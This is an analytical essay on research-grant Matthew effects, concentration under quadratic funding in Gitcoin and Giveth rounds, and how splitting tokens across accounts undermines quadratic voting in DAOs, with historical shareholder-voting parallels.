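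### Grants just above and below the line

Trying a song or signing a petition takes little effort, but a research grant can affect a whole career. Researchers who win early grants win more later, but they may have been better researchers to begin with. To isolate the effect of winning, economists and sociologists compare people who only just won with people who only just lost. If a funder supports the top 20 applicants, those ranked 20th and 21st are probably about equally good, and another set of reviewers might have reversed them. Any large difference in later success between narrow winners and narrow losers is therefore likely to come from the grant.

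*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compares young scientists in the Netherlands who narrowly won an early grant with those who narrowly lost. Of the narrow winners, 26% later won a mid-career grant, against 10% of the narrow losers. Over the eight years after the early grant, and not counting that grant, the winners received more than twice as much funding on average as the losers, a difference of about €180,000. They were also more likely to become full professors (28% against 19%).

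Bol and colleagues found no jump in later publications or citations at the funding threshold. A jump would have suggested that the early grant made winners more productive, and funders might then have been right to keep backing them. Bol and colleagues concluded that having won was itself an advantage, although the grant might also have given winners time to write better proposals.

The narrow losers also applied for mid-career grants less often than the winners (40% against 59%), though they were no more likely to have left academia or moved abroad. Dividing later wins by applications gives success rates of 25% for the losers who applied and 44% for the winners. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, the share of all losers who won a grant would have risen from 10% to about 15%, closing around a third of the gap. This is only an estimate, since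 those who didn't apply might have done better or worse than those who did.

*The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger study and finds a smaller effect. It covers 109,624 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and Canada. Overall, 26% of early winners later won funding, against 15% of early losers. Near the threshold, the figures were 20% and 18%. The study estimates the effect of winning at about 3 percentage points (the percentages are rounded) and attributes the rest of the 11-point gap to differences between the applicants.

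Even the small effect is uncertain. The estimate comes from 1,699 applications near the threshold and has p = 0.087, which in this study means a probability of about 9% that winning gave no advantage. Most of the programmes had no exact threshold score, so the researchers had to estimate one. They also counted only later applications to the same funder, which would exaggerate the effect if losers tended to apply elsewhere.

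The averages combine very different results from different funders. In Luxembourg, 46% of applicants who narrowly won a grant later won another, compared with 14% of those who narrowly lost, perhaps because the national fund encourages its grant holders to apply for more. At Canada's main health research funder, 50% of narrow losers won a later grant, compared with 38% of narrow winners, though the difference could be due to chance. That funder offers temporary grants to some highly ranked applicants who miss out, which may help them stay in the competition.

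### Who applies again

Traag and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates each applicant's quality from review scores and citations, which let them include applicants far from the threshold. For an applicant of average quality, the chance of applying again within five years was 36% after winning and 29% after losing. Winning didn't raise later review scores and may have lowered them slightly. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from winners trying again, not from reviewers favouring them. These results depend on how well citations and scores measure quality, but winners still reapplied more often under different assumptions and for nearly all the funders.

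*Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* also found that recognition keeps people contributing. Giving awards to a random selection of Wikipedia's most active editors raised their median output by 60% compared with the control group. Of the 19 editors who stopped contributing altogether, only five had received an award.

Giving up saves everyone's time if the people who do it have learned that they aren't good enough, as Rosen expected of would-be stars. But near the threshold the decision is largely luck, so a narrow loser learns very little from it about their ability.

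Others have suggested that rejection makes people stronger, because narrow losers who apply again have more citations than narrow winners who do. In data from Traag and colleagues, the losers' work between the two applications received 6.35 times the average number of citations for its field, compared with 3.90 times for the winners' work. But if only the most successful losers apply again, they would have more citations even if rejection had no effect. One of the study's reviewers noticed that the pattern came mostly from a single funder in Austria.

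A funder that changes only how it judges applications will not address this part of the Matthew effect. Suppose the Dutch funder hid past awards from reviewers, and every applicant for a mid-career grant then had a 35% chance of success. Narrow winners would still get the grant more often than narrow losers, 21% against 14%, because more of them would apply. If reviewers already treat winners and losers alike, as the larger study suggests, hiding past awards would not narrow the gap.

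Quadratic funding has the same limitation. It changes how much each donation counts, but it can't match donations to a project that has stopped taking part. Concentration can also appear to fall when losing projects leave. If five of ten projects share all the money equally and the other five get nothing, the Gini coefficient is 0.50. If those five don't enter the next round and the others again share equally, the Gini among the entrants is zero, although the same five projects still receive all the money.

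In Times Higher Education's *Help ‘near miss’ researchers reapply for funding, says study*, Traag recommends an inexpensive remedy, telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, along with temporary funding for those who narrowly miss out. A reviewer of the study suggested shorter grants, which would give more people a chance to be lucky, and a lifetime limit for researchers who have already won a great deal. But with shorter grants, researchers would spend more time writing applications and have less job security.

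## Whether quadratic funding spreads money or favours popular projects

Quadratic funding reduces rich donors' influence but favours popular projects, so its effect on concentration depends on whether rich donors or popularity would give projects the bigger advantage in a given round, and on the limits organisers have added to the formula.

### The square of the number of donors

Suppose three projects share a $10,000 matching pool and every donor gives $10. A project with n donors then has a claim on the pool of 10 × n × (n − 1) dollars, which grows roughly with the square of the number of donors.

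| Donors | Donations | Share of donations | Claim | Share of match | Match paid | Total funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $100 | 4% | $900 | 0.2% | $21 | $121 |
| 50 | $500 | 19% | $24,500 | 6% | $579 | $1,079 |
| 200 | $2,000 | 77% | $398,000 | 94% | $9,400 | $11,400 |

The largest project receives 77% of the donations and 94% of the match. The Gini coefficient is 0.49 for the donations and 0.63 for the match, and the maximum possible with three projects is 0.67.

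A fourth project with one rich donor, who gives $2,000, would raise as much as the project with 200 donors, and each would have 43% of all donations. After the match, the rich donor's project would have 14% of the total funding and the popular one would have 78%. QF would therefore nearly cancel the lead that came from one large donation, but greatly enlarge the lead that came from many donors.

The leader's share also depends on how divided its rivals are. If two projects split the donors 70/30, squaring turns this into about 84/16. If five equal projects share the 30% instead, the leader gets 96%. *Mitigate Quadratic Funding Inequality with a Progressive Tax System* describes a similar case in a round on the website HackerLink, where one project won over 70% of the votes and 95% of the matching pool. To the organisers' surprise, most of its support came from a community it had mobilised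 rather than from fake accounts. Hardly any new projects entered for almost two weeks. Entries picked up again after the leader offered to give away up to half of its match.

The proposal that came out of this episode taxes a leading project each time it gains a vote. Apart from a small exemption, the leader keeps a fraction (1 − s)² of each addition to its claim, where s is its share of all claims. A project with 70% of the claims would keep 9% of what the next vote would otherwise add. The proposal includes a simulation in which the results are more evenly distributed, but no data from a real round.

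### Gitcoin's early rounds

Four gifts made up nearly half of the money donated in Gitcoin's third round. *Review of Gitcoin Quadratic Funding Round 3* (Buterin, 2019) reports that 477 people gave $163,279 to 80 projects, with another $100,000 in the matching pool. The four gifts were $37,500 to Lighthouse, which makes software for running Ethereum, and $12,500 to each of three other projects. Together they were 28% of the total including the match.

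The round used Buterin's discount for pairs of donors, which gave large gifts even less weight than ordinary QF does. A software-testing project that relied on two gifts of $4,500 got a match of $415, when ordinary QF would have paid $2,000. A teaching project whose largest gift was $100 got $1,274 instead of $750. In some cases, a donor's first dollar drew more than $100 in matching money. Raising a gift from $32 to $64 drew at most about $1 in matching money for each extra dollar, and anything above $100 drew almost none.

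But popular projects got more match for each dollar donated. Prysm and Nimbus were both developing software for the same planned upgrade of Ethereum. Prysm received $3,848 in donations and $8,566 in match, while Nimbus received $1,129 in donations and $496 in match. Prysm therefore had 77% of the pair's donations and 95% of their match, almost the same shares as the largest project in the table above. Buterin found it hard to believe that Prysm was so much more of a public good, and attributed at least part of the gap to "inequality of attention".

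As a remedy, Buterin suggested trying an exponent of 1.5 in the formula instead of 2. In the three-project example, this would lower the largest project's share of the match only from 94% to 89%. Any exponent above 1 gives a project with more donors a larger match per donor.

The pair discount did little to reduce the advantage of popular projects. Buterin had hoped it would favour projects that appealed to several separate groups, but he found no such effect, because Ethereum's supporters weren't divided enough. *Pairwise coordination subsidies* reports a later recalculation of the seventh round with and without the discount. The discount reduced most projects' funding slightly, by no more than about $100.

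A project can be popular in a round without being well funded elsewhere. One surprise in round 3 was Austin Griffith, who received $23,911 for work that included a very simple digital wallet. Buterin had barely noticed the wallet, and thought that technical insiders like himself undervalued such things. If the Ethereum Foundation mainly pays for technology, a round can concentrate money on one neglected developer and still spread funding more widely across the field.

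The next round reflected less well on quadratic funding. In a review that HackerNoon republished, Buterin describes how a Twitter account that promoted Ethereum led the media category, with a projected match of more than $20,000 from a pool of $75,000. Its match fell to $11,316 over the following ten days as other projects gained support. A Twitter account advertises itself through its ordinary work, while a software team has to stop work to advertise, and the formula multiplies the account's advantage. Weyl had argued that fame matters less in quadratic voting because a famous option attracts votes against it as well as for it, but donors in quadratic funding can't give against a project. Buterin wanted to try letting them, though he worried that it would make people more hostile to each other.

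### Claims, small gifts and favours returned

By late 2020, Gitcoin's rounds were large enough for Pasquini to check the square law directly. In the seventh and eighth rounds, the match a project could claim grew roughly with the square of its number of donors. Claims in the main categories exceeded the matching pool within four days. By the end of the round, they were 12 to 20 times the size of the pool in the seventh and 50 to 120 times in the eighth.

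In the seventh round, donors tended to give less as claims on the matching pools grew, perhaps because the site showed them how little their money would add. Pasquini found no increase in giving when sponsors enlarged the main pools by a quarter partway through the round. The claims were so large that the extra money hardly changed the match.

Four out of five gifts in Gitcoin's seventh round were below about $10, and the average donor made nearly seven gifts. Some were favours, since about two of every ten gifts that a project's team members made to other projects drew a gift in return. Pasquini calls this 20% a minimum in one place, because Gitcoin's records miss some team members, and a maximum in another, so it is safest to read it as about a fifth.

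Project teams can profit by trading gifts. Suppose a team divides its money equally among 25 other projects. If the sponsor paid all matching claims in full, the team would profit once more than five of those projects gave the same amount back. If the pool covered only a twentieth of the claims, at least 15 would have to do so. This helps teams that know many other teams. The figures don't show whether teams are striking bargains, though, since programmers often depend on each other's software and may just want to support it.

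### What a matching cap does

Most of Gitcoin's rounds now have a matching cap, a limit on the share of the pool that one project may receive. Miller and colleagues explain that the excess goes to projects below the cap. In the example of the three projects, suppose the cap is 40%, or $4,000. The project with 200 donors then gets $4,000 instead of $9,400, the project with 50 donors also gets $4,000, and the project with ten donors gets $2,000 instead of $21.

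A cap set by the organisers limits how much of the matching pool any one project can receive, which the quadratic funding formula doesn't do. Among projects that reach the cap, this limit determines the match instead of the formula, so a project with 50 donors receives as much as one with 200.

In its twelfth round, which had more than 1,800 projects, Gitcoin introduced a cap of 2.5% of the matching pool per project. Half of the projects raised less than about $150 from donors, and the typical match was close to zero. *Gitcoin Grants Round 1 to12*, an analysis on Gitcoin's forum, notes that projects needed a much smaller match to be in the top tenth than in other recent rounds, and suggests the cap as the reason. A more likely reason is that many new projects had few donors. The cap can't explain the drop, because at most 40 projects could each receive 2.5% of the pool, while the top tenth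 contained at least 180. Moving money from those 40 to lower-ranked projects would, if anything, have raised the match of the 180th.

Better evidence comes from a round in June 2023, a few months before CO-QF, in which 60 projects shared about $20,000 with a cap of 10%. Gitcoin's results page lists donations, number of contributions and match for 15 of the largest projects, four of which reached the cap. We can estimate what those four would have received without the cap by multiplying each project's donations by its number of contributions, which is close to the QF claim if all gifts to a project are the same size. For the 11 projects below the cap, this method predicts the relative size of the match to within about a third.

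| The 15 listed projects | Share of the four largest | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Donations | 57% | 0.37 |
| Match without the cap (estimate) | 80% | 0.60 |
| Match actually paid | 49% | 0.34 |
| Donations and match together | 55% | 0.36 |

Quadratic funding alone would have made the match far more concentrated than the donations, but with the cap, the match was less concentrated than the donations. Donations were 79% of these projects' money, however, so the effect on total funding was tiny. The figures also leave out the other 45 projects.

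The cap helped projects just below it the most. Karma, which makes tools for online governance, raised $11,367 and got 18 cents of match per dollar. A dashboard for tracking book sales and donations raised $3,698 and got 49 cents, while a trading card game that raised $1,964 got only 13 cents. A cap limits matching for the top projects, but among the rest, those with more donors still have an advantage.

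### Telling the cap apart from CO-QF

Gitcoin's recent rounds combine a cap with CO-QF, and either could produce equal payouts at the top. Giveth, a donation platform, ran two rounds in October 2025 as part of Gitcoin's twenty-fourth season of grants (GG24). These rounds help separate the two effects, because the cap affected payouts in only one of them.

In the round for developer tools, 55 projects shared $200,000, with each project's match capped at 5% of the pool. Ten projects hit the cap and received $10,000 each, so fewer than a fifth of the projects took half the pool. Giveth (2025) also published the match per donor, which can be used to calculate the number of donors. Human Passport, which makes identity-checking software, had 604 donors, while the capped project with the fewest had 29. If all gifts had been equal and every donor had qualified, ordinary QF without a cap would have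 given Human Passport about 450 times as much as that project.

Human Passport got no more than the others because of the cap, but that doesn't explain how a project with 29 donors reached the cap. If gifts were equal and the 45 uncapped projects had similar numbers of donors, ordinary QF with the same cap would have paid that project roughly $3,300. The rest must have come from CO-QF, unusually large gifts or popular projects losing donors to the identity checks.

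In the other round, 23 projects that worked on common standards, infrastructure and data shared $100,000. The cap was 15%, and nobody reached it. The five largest payouts were still almost equal:

| Project | Donors | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Silvi | 56 | $10,913 |
| Regen Claims Engine | 61 | $10,865 |
| WebHash | 59 | $10,663 |
| Hypercerts Foundation | 23 | $10,312 |
| Superchain Eco | 82 | $10,047 |

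If all gifts had been equal, ordinary QF would have paid Superchain Eco 13 times as much as Hypercerts. Hypercerts received one of the round's two largest gifts, $379, but a single gift is unlikely to close a gap that large. CO-QF broke the link between the number of donors and the match, and the cap played no part in this. However, the top five projects still took 53% of the pool, so the money was not spread widely.

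These rules now almost entirely determine how much each project receives. Luz (2025), in *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*, reports that donors gave $12 for every $100 of matching money in the two rounds, down from $19 a year before. In the third round, in 2019, they gave $163 for every $100.

### The same donations under two rules

A cleaner test is to calculate the payouts from one set of donations under both formulas. Gitcoin's *[GG22 Retrospective]* does this for a round in late 2024, in which 17 projects shared $25,000. It lists the ten projects that received the most under CO-QF, so subtraction gives the combined match of the other seven.

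| Share of the match | Ordinary QF | CO-QF |
|---|---|---|
| Largest project | 20% | 18% |
| Three largest | 50% | 45% |
| Four largest | 64% | 55% |
| The seven unlisted projects | 14% | 10% |

CO-QF moved money from the top projects to those in the middle, not to the smallest. Open Source Observer rose from $872 under QF to $2,447 under CO-QF, while Giveth, which was also raising money in the round, fell from $4,110 to $2,078. Among the ten listed projects, the Gini coefficient is 0.40 under QF and 0.29 under CO-QF. If the seven others had split their money equally under each rule, the coefficients for all 17 would be almost the same, at 0.48 and 0.47. The seven were bound to look somewhat worse under CO-QF, since they are by definition the projects that did badly under it.

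The comparison also understates how much CO-QF reduced the largest share. The largest project under QF received 20%, which was the round's cap, and would have received more without it. An 18% cap would have changed nothing under CO-QF, where the largest project received 17.8%, although the organisers concluded that it would have made the round even fairer.

CO-QF's formula is meant to resist fake and coordinated donors. In Gitcoin's *[PASSED] GG20 Program Round Matching Results*, staff call its shift of money from top projects to smaller ones an "unintended side effect". Payouts can still be concentrated under CO-QF. *Announcing Round #1 Results* shows that in a round on the Avalanche blockchain, which used CO-QF with a cap of 10%, three of the 25 projects reached the cap and seven projects received 62% of the pool.

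### Projects that bring their own supporters

Recon, a company that took part in the GG24 round for developer tools, ranked fifth in donations received and thirteenth in number of donors, but 28th in matching money. One of its founders asked why in a comment on Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), saying that the team had spent a lot of time promoting its fundraising appeal.

Giveth replied that only nine of the donations, worth about $150, had qualified for a match. Donors had to pass an identity check and give more than $1. Of the nine who qualified, four had given only to Recon, and CO-QF gives such donors much less weight. The eligibility rules had therefore excluded most of Recon's support before CO-QF had any effect.

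In other cases, CO-QF seems to have mattered more. In the comments on Gitcoin's *GG23 OSS Program Quadratic Funding Results* (2025), a participant noted that ABI Ninja had raised $80 from 41 people and got a match of $5,298, while SuperUI had raised $250 from 79 people and got $356. Another project, dDevKit, came fifth in number of donors but 22nd in match after its team recruited many people who had never used Gitcoin. Staff attributed this to CO-QF and advised teams to ask their supporters to give to other projects too.

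Supporters who follow that advice are no more independent than before. CO-QF's bias towards projects that the site's regular donors already know is also a Matthew effect. A Gini coefficient doesn't detect it, because payouts can be quite equal among those projects.

Some organisers have changed the rule for this reason. Gitcoin's *gg21 opencivics collaborative research retrospective* reports that the organisers chose the hybrid of CO-QF and ordinary QF, and tried a minimum match of $1,000 so that every project could do some of its planned work. Gitcoin's *gg22 ma earth grants round retrospective* reports that the team dropped CO-QF because it was too hard on newcomers. The match then varied more between projects than in the team's previous round, though other things had changed too, including a new way to donate through PayPal.

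### Compared with other ways of giving grants

All of this compares versions of QF with one another or with the donations. A sponsor might also want to know whether QF spreads money more evenly than a committee would. Beacon Labs' *A Retrospective Quantitative Review of Crypto Grants Programs* looks at four programmes. Small committees chose the recipients at the cryptocurrency exchanges Uniswap and dYdX. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, left the decisions to people who were elected by token holders or met set criteria. Gitcoin, which used QF, made the most grants, and its grants varied least in size, even when measured as shares of each programme's total spending.

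That division makes the gaps between shares smaller when there are more recipients, even if the money is spread just as unevenly. Suppose two programmes both give half of their recipients three times as much as the other half. If one has ten recipients, their shares are 5% and 15%, a gap of 10 percentage points. If the other has 1,000, the shares are 0.05% and 0.15%, a gap of 0.1 percentage points. The second gap is a hundred times smaller, although both programmes have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Gitcoin's small variation may therefore partly reflect its large number of grants.

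Even with a better measure, the comparison couldn't show that QF was the cause. Beacon Labs picked the programmes and recipients arbitrarily, and the programmes had different budgets, periods and aims. Uniswap paid for specific work on its own system, which calls for a few large grants, while Gitcoin supported a wide range of public goods. Only one of the four programmes used QF, and Beacon Labs says the sample is too small for an accurate analysis.

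Gitcoin's 2025 funding allows a rough comparison, because it ran QF alongside a round in which 61 selected voters rewarded past achievements. Each method distributed about $600,000. Gitcoin (2025) reports that the top tenth of recipients got about 45% of the match under QF and about 60% of the money in the other round. But QF covered 235 projects, many of them young, while the voters chose among 30 established ones, so the top tenth was about 24 projects under QF and three in the other round. The QF rounds also used CO-QF and caps.

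Nobody appears to have randomly assigned similar projects or communities to QF or another funding rule and compared the results. Recalculating past rounds would be much easier. Organisers could publish what each project would have received under ordinary QF, CO-QF and an equal split, each with and without the cap. But these calculations hold donations fixed, and people may donate differently under a different rule.

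## Whether one owner can pass as many voters

People can also respond to a rule by changing how many names they use. If large holders get fewer votes per token, an owner gains by posing as several smaller ones. This is splitting, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Suppose an organisation gives each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. An owner with w tokens has √w votes under one name. With the tokens divided equally among n names, the owner has

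n × √(w/n) = √(nw)

With 100 tokens, that is 10 votes under one name, 20 under four names and 100 under a hundred.

Quadratic funding rewards splitting even more. A gift of c dollars counts as n × c when it is split equally among n names, so $100 given through ten accounts creates a claim to $900 in matching funds, while the same $100 from one account draws no match. A matching cap gives projects a similar incentive, because a project that has reached the cap could enter the next round as two. Splitting money across names makes no difference only when votes or matching funds are strictly proportional to what each person puts in.

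### East India Company stock

Shareholders were splitting their holdings to gain votes long before computers. *The 'Little Parliament'* (Bowen, 1991) explains that the East India Company gave one vote in its shareholders' assembly to anyone with at least £500 of stock. They could vote even if they had owned the stock for only an hour. In the 1760s, parties led by Robert Clive, a former governor of Bengal, and Laurence Sulivan, a powerful director, competed for control of the company. Wealthy supporters divided large holdings into lots of £500 and put them in the names of friends, so that £3,000 of stock could bring six votes instead of one.

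In March 1764, Clive proposed limiting the vote to people who had held their stock for four months. He stood to benefit, because many of his supporters had already held theirs long enough, according to *Clive in the English Political World, 1761–64* (1948).

In 1767 Parliament passed a law making shareholders wait six months before voting. In 1773 it extended the wait to a year and changed the scale to one vote for £1,000 of stock, two for £3,000, and more for larger holdings. Splitting £3,000 now brought three votes instead of two, a much smaller gain than before. But Parliament reduced the gain partly by giving large shareholders more votes, and it took the vote away from everyone with less than £1,000.

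### American companies that limited large shareholders

Many early American companies used a milder discount. *When Did Ownership Separate from Control?* (Hilt, 2007) examined the charters of all 812 businesses that New York State incorporated between 1790 and 1825. About 45% had graduated voting, which gave large shareholders fewer votes per share, while 48% had one vote per share. Alexander Hamilton's charter for the Bank of New York gave one vote for each of the first four shares, then fewer votes per share, down to one vote for every five shares above ten. A person with 100 shares therefore had 25 votes, compared with a total of 100 votes for 25 people with four shares each.

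Hilt (2013), in *Shareholder voting rights in early American corporations*, finds the pattern of charters consistent with an effort to protect small investors. Directors at the time could easily use a company's money for their own benefit, and small investors had few other protections.

Graduated voting reduced large shareholders' votes on paper. Hilt matched the charters to tax records from the 1820s, which include complete shareholder lists for 132 companies. In toll-road companies, nearly all of which had graduated voting, the largest tenth of shareholders owned 54% of the shares on average but had 37% of the votes. The Gini coefficient was 0.62 for shares and 0.45 for votes.

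Within the same industry, the largest tenth of shareholders held about the same proportion of the shares whether or not the company had graduated voting. This suggests that most large shareholders accepted the loss of votes rather than splitting their holdings, since splitting would have left fewer large holdings on the lists of companies with graduated voting.

Hilt also looked for shareholders with the same surname, because an owner could easily have put extra shares in relatives' names. Shared surnames were only very slightly more common under graduated voting. Companies with graduated voting also had more names on their shareholder lists, which could mean either that they attracted more small investors or that some owners split their shares among several names. Splitting certainly occurred at the Second Bank of the United States, whose rules were especially harsh on large shareholders.

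Bodenhorn (2014), in *Voting Rights, Shareholdings, and Leverage at Nineteenth-Century U.S. Banks*, found that limits on large shareholders' votes led to less concentrated ownership and less reliance on borrowed money. At least part of the change in ownership was probably real. If large shareholders had only split their shares among several names, ownership would have looked more widely spread, but the same people would still have been running the banks, which makes the lower borrowing hard to explain.

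A shareholder in 1826 who wanted to vote under extra names had to find people to trust with legal ownership of the shares, whereas a cryptocurrency owner can open any number of accounts and control them all.

### A limit on every rule based on balances

This difference matters most to DAOs, organisations that run their treasury and rules through blockchain software and usually let token holders vote. Most large DAOs give each token one vote, so a few rich holders can dominate. Quadratic voting looks like an obvious remedy.

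Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, proved that neither QV nor any similar rule can work there without verified identities. Their theorem covers every rule that sets an account's votes only by its balance. Let f(x) be the number of votes for a balance of x tokens, and let V*(a) be the most votes that someone with a tokens can get by splitting. If any balance at all brings votes, there is a constant γ greater than zero such that, for all sufficiently large a,

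V*(a) ≥ γ × a

A determined holder's power therefore grows at least in proportion to their wealth. The proof takes only a few steps:

1. Choose a balance m that brings some votes, so that f(m) is greater than zero.
2. Someone with at least 2m tokens has enough for at least a/(2m) accounts of that size.
3. Together, these accounts have at least a × f(m)/(2m) votes.
4. Since m and f(m) are fixed, this number is proportional to a.

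A rich owner can avoid any discount on large balances, however heavy, by spreading their holdings across many small accounts.

Each extra account costs the same as the one before, so transaction fees don't deter splitting in the way supporters of QV for DAOs had hoped. If every account costs *c* tokens in fees, an owner with *a* tokens can get at most about *a*/(2√*c*) votes under QV, leaving aside any fixed setup cost.

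| Tokens owned | Votes under one name | Most votes, fee of 1 token per account | Most votes, fee of 4 tokens per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |

Quadrupling the fee halves the votes of everyone who splits their tokens, so someone with 100 times as many tokens still gets 100 times as many votes. A minimum balance for voting also reduces the votes per token but keeps votes proportional to tokens.

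A fee that rose with each additional account could stop one owner's influence from growing in proportion to their spending, but organisers would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. Connection-oriented quadratic funding has a similar difficulty because it can discount only the ties that organisers can see.

### Whose votes the rule discounts

Suppose a DAO has 1,000 members with 100 tokens each and one member with 10,000. The fee is one token per account.

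| Rule and behaviour | Richest member's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| One vote per token | 9% |
| QV, everyone uses one name | 1% |
| QV, only the richest member splits | 33% |

QV does what its supporters want if everyone uses one name, but if only the richest member splits its tokens among many names, that member has far more influence than under the rule QV was meant to improve on. The ordinary members still have 10 votes each for their 100 tokens, while the richest has 5,000 votes for 10,000 tokens. Votes then grow with tokens at a feedback exponent of 1/2 for ordinary members and 1 for the richest, whom QV was supposed to restrain.

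The other members could split their tokens too. If everyone did, influence would again be proportional to wealth, and the members would have spent a lot on fees. Circle's *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), a summary by the cryptocurrency company where the researchers work, explains why most people won't. In its example, the richest member spends half of their tokens on fees. That loss may be acceptable to someone who expects a large profit from winning the vote, but not to someone who just wants to keep their tokens and have a say.

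### Fifty votes replayed

To estimate how much splitting could matter in practice, Bennett and colleagues took the ten proposals most recently completed as of April 2026 in each of five DAOs. For each proposal, they calculated how many votes the participants would have had under QV if each account had belonged to a different person, and what it would cost a newcomer to match that total by splitting.

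| DAO | Average cost with one vote per token | Average cost under QV | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ENS | $9.7 million | $6,600 | 1,472 times |
| Compound | $11.6 million | $6,400 | 1,820 times |
| ZKsync | $40.7 million | $34,700 | 1,172 times |
| Arbitrum | $72.2 million | $24,000 | 3,006 times |
| Uniswap | $302.6 million | $74,900 | 4,039 times |

With $74,900 in a single account, the newcomer would have only about 1/259 of the votes needed on Uniswap. Because an account's votes grow with the square root of its balance, getting enough votes from one account would take about 259² times as much money, or roughly $5 billion. A takeover under QV would therefore cost about 17 times as much as under proportional voting for someone who uses one account, but only about 1/4,000 as much for someone who splits the money across many accounts.

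Discounting large balances more heavily makes it cheaper for one owner to pass as many voters. In a DAO, the fourth-power price that Eguia and Xefteris considered corresponds to taking the fourth root of each balance. Under this rule, the cost of matching Uniswap's voters falls to about $1,300.

Higher fees would help little, because the cost of matching the other voters rises only with the square root of the fee. Bringing that cost back to $302.6 million on Uniswap would require fees about 16 million times higher, which honest voters would also have to pay.

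These figures come from applying QV to past votes, and nobody actually attempted a takeover. The calculation also assumes that honest voters don't react, though an obvious takeover attempt would probably lead more of them to vote. Typically, only about 5% of a DAO's tokens are used to vote. If all the others were used too, and their owners resembled the existing voters, the cost of a takeover on Uniswap under QV would rise about twentyfold, to $1.5 million. That is still a small fraction of the cost under proportional voting at the original turnout.

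The calculation may also exaggerate the gap because some accounts in the voting records belong to delegates, who vote with other people's tokens as well as their own. Taking the square root of a delegate's whole total gives the honest side fewer votes than it would have if each owner voted separately. On the other hand, the newcomer has to match everyone who took part, including people who might have voted the same way.

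Attackers have a motive to gain voting power. In 2023, an attacker bought enough tokens to threaten Indexed Finance, a DAO that used ordinary token voting, and the DAO destroyed its own treasury to keep the attacker from taking it.

### Checking that voters are different people

The most direct defence is proof of personhood, a system meant to give each person only one credential. Worldcoin uses biometric scans for this, BrightID uses people's social connections, and Gitcoin Passport combines several kinds of evidence of identity. If nobody can get more than k credentials, splitting multiplies a person's votes by at most √k. Someone with four credentials would have twice as many votes as they should, but their votes would again grow only with the square root of their wealth.

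If credentials are for sale at a steady price, though, that price is another fee per account. If it made each account 100 times more expensive, matching the honest vote on Uniswap would cost ten times as much, or about $750,000, which is still 400 times less than under proportional voting. A large purchase might drive up the price or attract attention, so the protection could be better than this. Bennett and colleagues conclude that proof of personhood stops a takeover only if getting the credentials costs more than the attacker expects to gain. A check that is good enough for a small grants round may therefore be too weak for a DAO with hundreds of millions of dollars.

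Stricter checks may require people to submit to a biometric scan or reveal their identity to a company they don't trust. Those who can't or won't lose their vote. If they are mostly poorer people, the check excludes many of the voters QV was supposed to help.

There is little evidence on how well these checks work in practice. Bennett and colleagues give no figures for how often one person obtains several credentials or how often a genuine person fails to get one. Both numbers matter for judging a case like Recon's in Giveth's round for developer tools, where the eligibility rules excluded most of the company's support. The rules may have kept out fake donors, or they may have turned away real supporters who didn't want to complete a check to make a small gift. Organisers would have to follow up a sample of the rejected donors to find out. They would also need to know what a credential sells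 for, since that determines how much protection it gives.

A real person can also obtain a credential and then let someone else use it. *Liquefaction* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) showed that owners can privately rent out credentials tied to a blockchain address, though applications can guard against this by requiring proof that one person has full control of the address. Even then, that person can vote on someone else's behalf. The friends who held East India Company stock for richer shareholders would all have passed a test of personhood.

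### Waiting periods and second votes

Some DAOs could do what Parliament did and require people to hold tokens for some time before voting. This deters last-minute interference, but Bennett and colleagues point out that an attacker can prepare months ahead. A refundable deposit for each account also ties up an attacker's money but doesn't necessarily cost them much.

Bennett and colleagues think combining QV with another vote is more practical. A proposal would have to pass in two chambers, one using QV and the other giving each token one vote. Someone trying to force a proposal through Uniswap would then still have to overcome the $302.6 million barrier in the second chamber. Blocking a proposal, however, requires winning in only one chamber. An attacker could do that cheaply under QV, and the largest holders could do it in the other chamber with the tokens they already have. Two chambers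 therefore protect the treasury better than they protect ordinary members' ability to pass proposals.

An identity quorum requires a minimum number of verified people to support a proposal, in addition to a sufficient total under QV. Unverified members can still vote, so this excludes fewer people than verifying every voter. If the minimum is too high, useful proposals fail because few members take part, and if it is too low, an attacker can buy enough credentials to reach it. Once a proposal meets the quorum, votes from one owner's multiple accounts still count in full.

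Organisers with a reliable list of voters would need none of these additions. A company can give each employee one account, and a city can use its electoral roll, so the theorem doesn't rule out QV there. Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley based their case for QV on each voter having one verified identity. Bennett and colleagues note that the two also warned against using QV for important decisions without central identity checks. A DAO with anonymous members in many countries has no such list, and creating one would end the open, anonymous membership that attracted many of its members.

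## Whether equal voting rules produce equal influence

A perfect identity check would stop one owner from voting under a hundred names, but it wouldn't raise turnout. In the earlier example, 1,000 members of a DAO hold 100 tokens each and one member holds 10,000. If everybody votes, the richest member has 9% of the votes with one vote per token and 1% under quadratic voting. If only 50 of the ordinary members vote, those shares rise to 67% and 17%. Quadratic voting still greatly reduces the richest member's share, but that share is about seventeen times what it would be with full turnout.

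### Who votes

That turnout is realistic. Falk, Pathan and colleagues (2024), in *Blockchain Governance*, collected voting records up to December 2022 from four large DAOs: Aave and Compound, which arrange loans; Uniswap, which runs an exchange; and Lido, which pools deposits that help run Ethereum.

| DAO | Average voters per proposal | Average share of all tokens cast |
|---|---|---|
| Aave | 122 | 3.2% |
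| Compound | 72 | 7.7% |
| Lido | 6.5 | 5.6% |
| Uniswap | 773 | 4.6% |

In all four, the three or four largest voters together could have decided almost every proposal. Uniswap had more than a hundred times as many voters as Lido, but winning a vote took a similar number of people in both.

Turnout looks much the same in newer data. Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) find in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that voters in the median DAO cast 4.3% of the token supply. This understates participation somewhat, because the supply includes tokens that nobody can vote with yet. But even as a share of tokens in circulation, turnout on Compound and Uniswap was below 15% in 2022, compared with about 70% at American companies' shareholder meetings.

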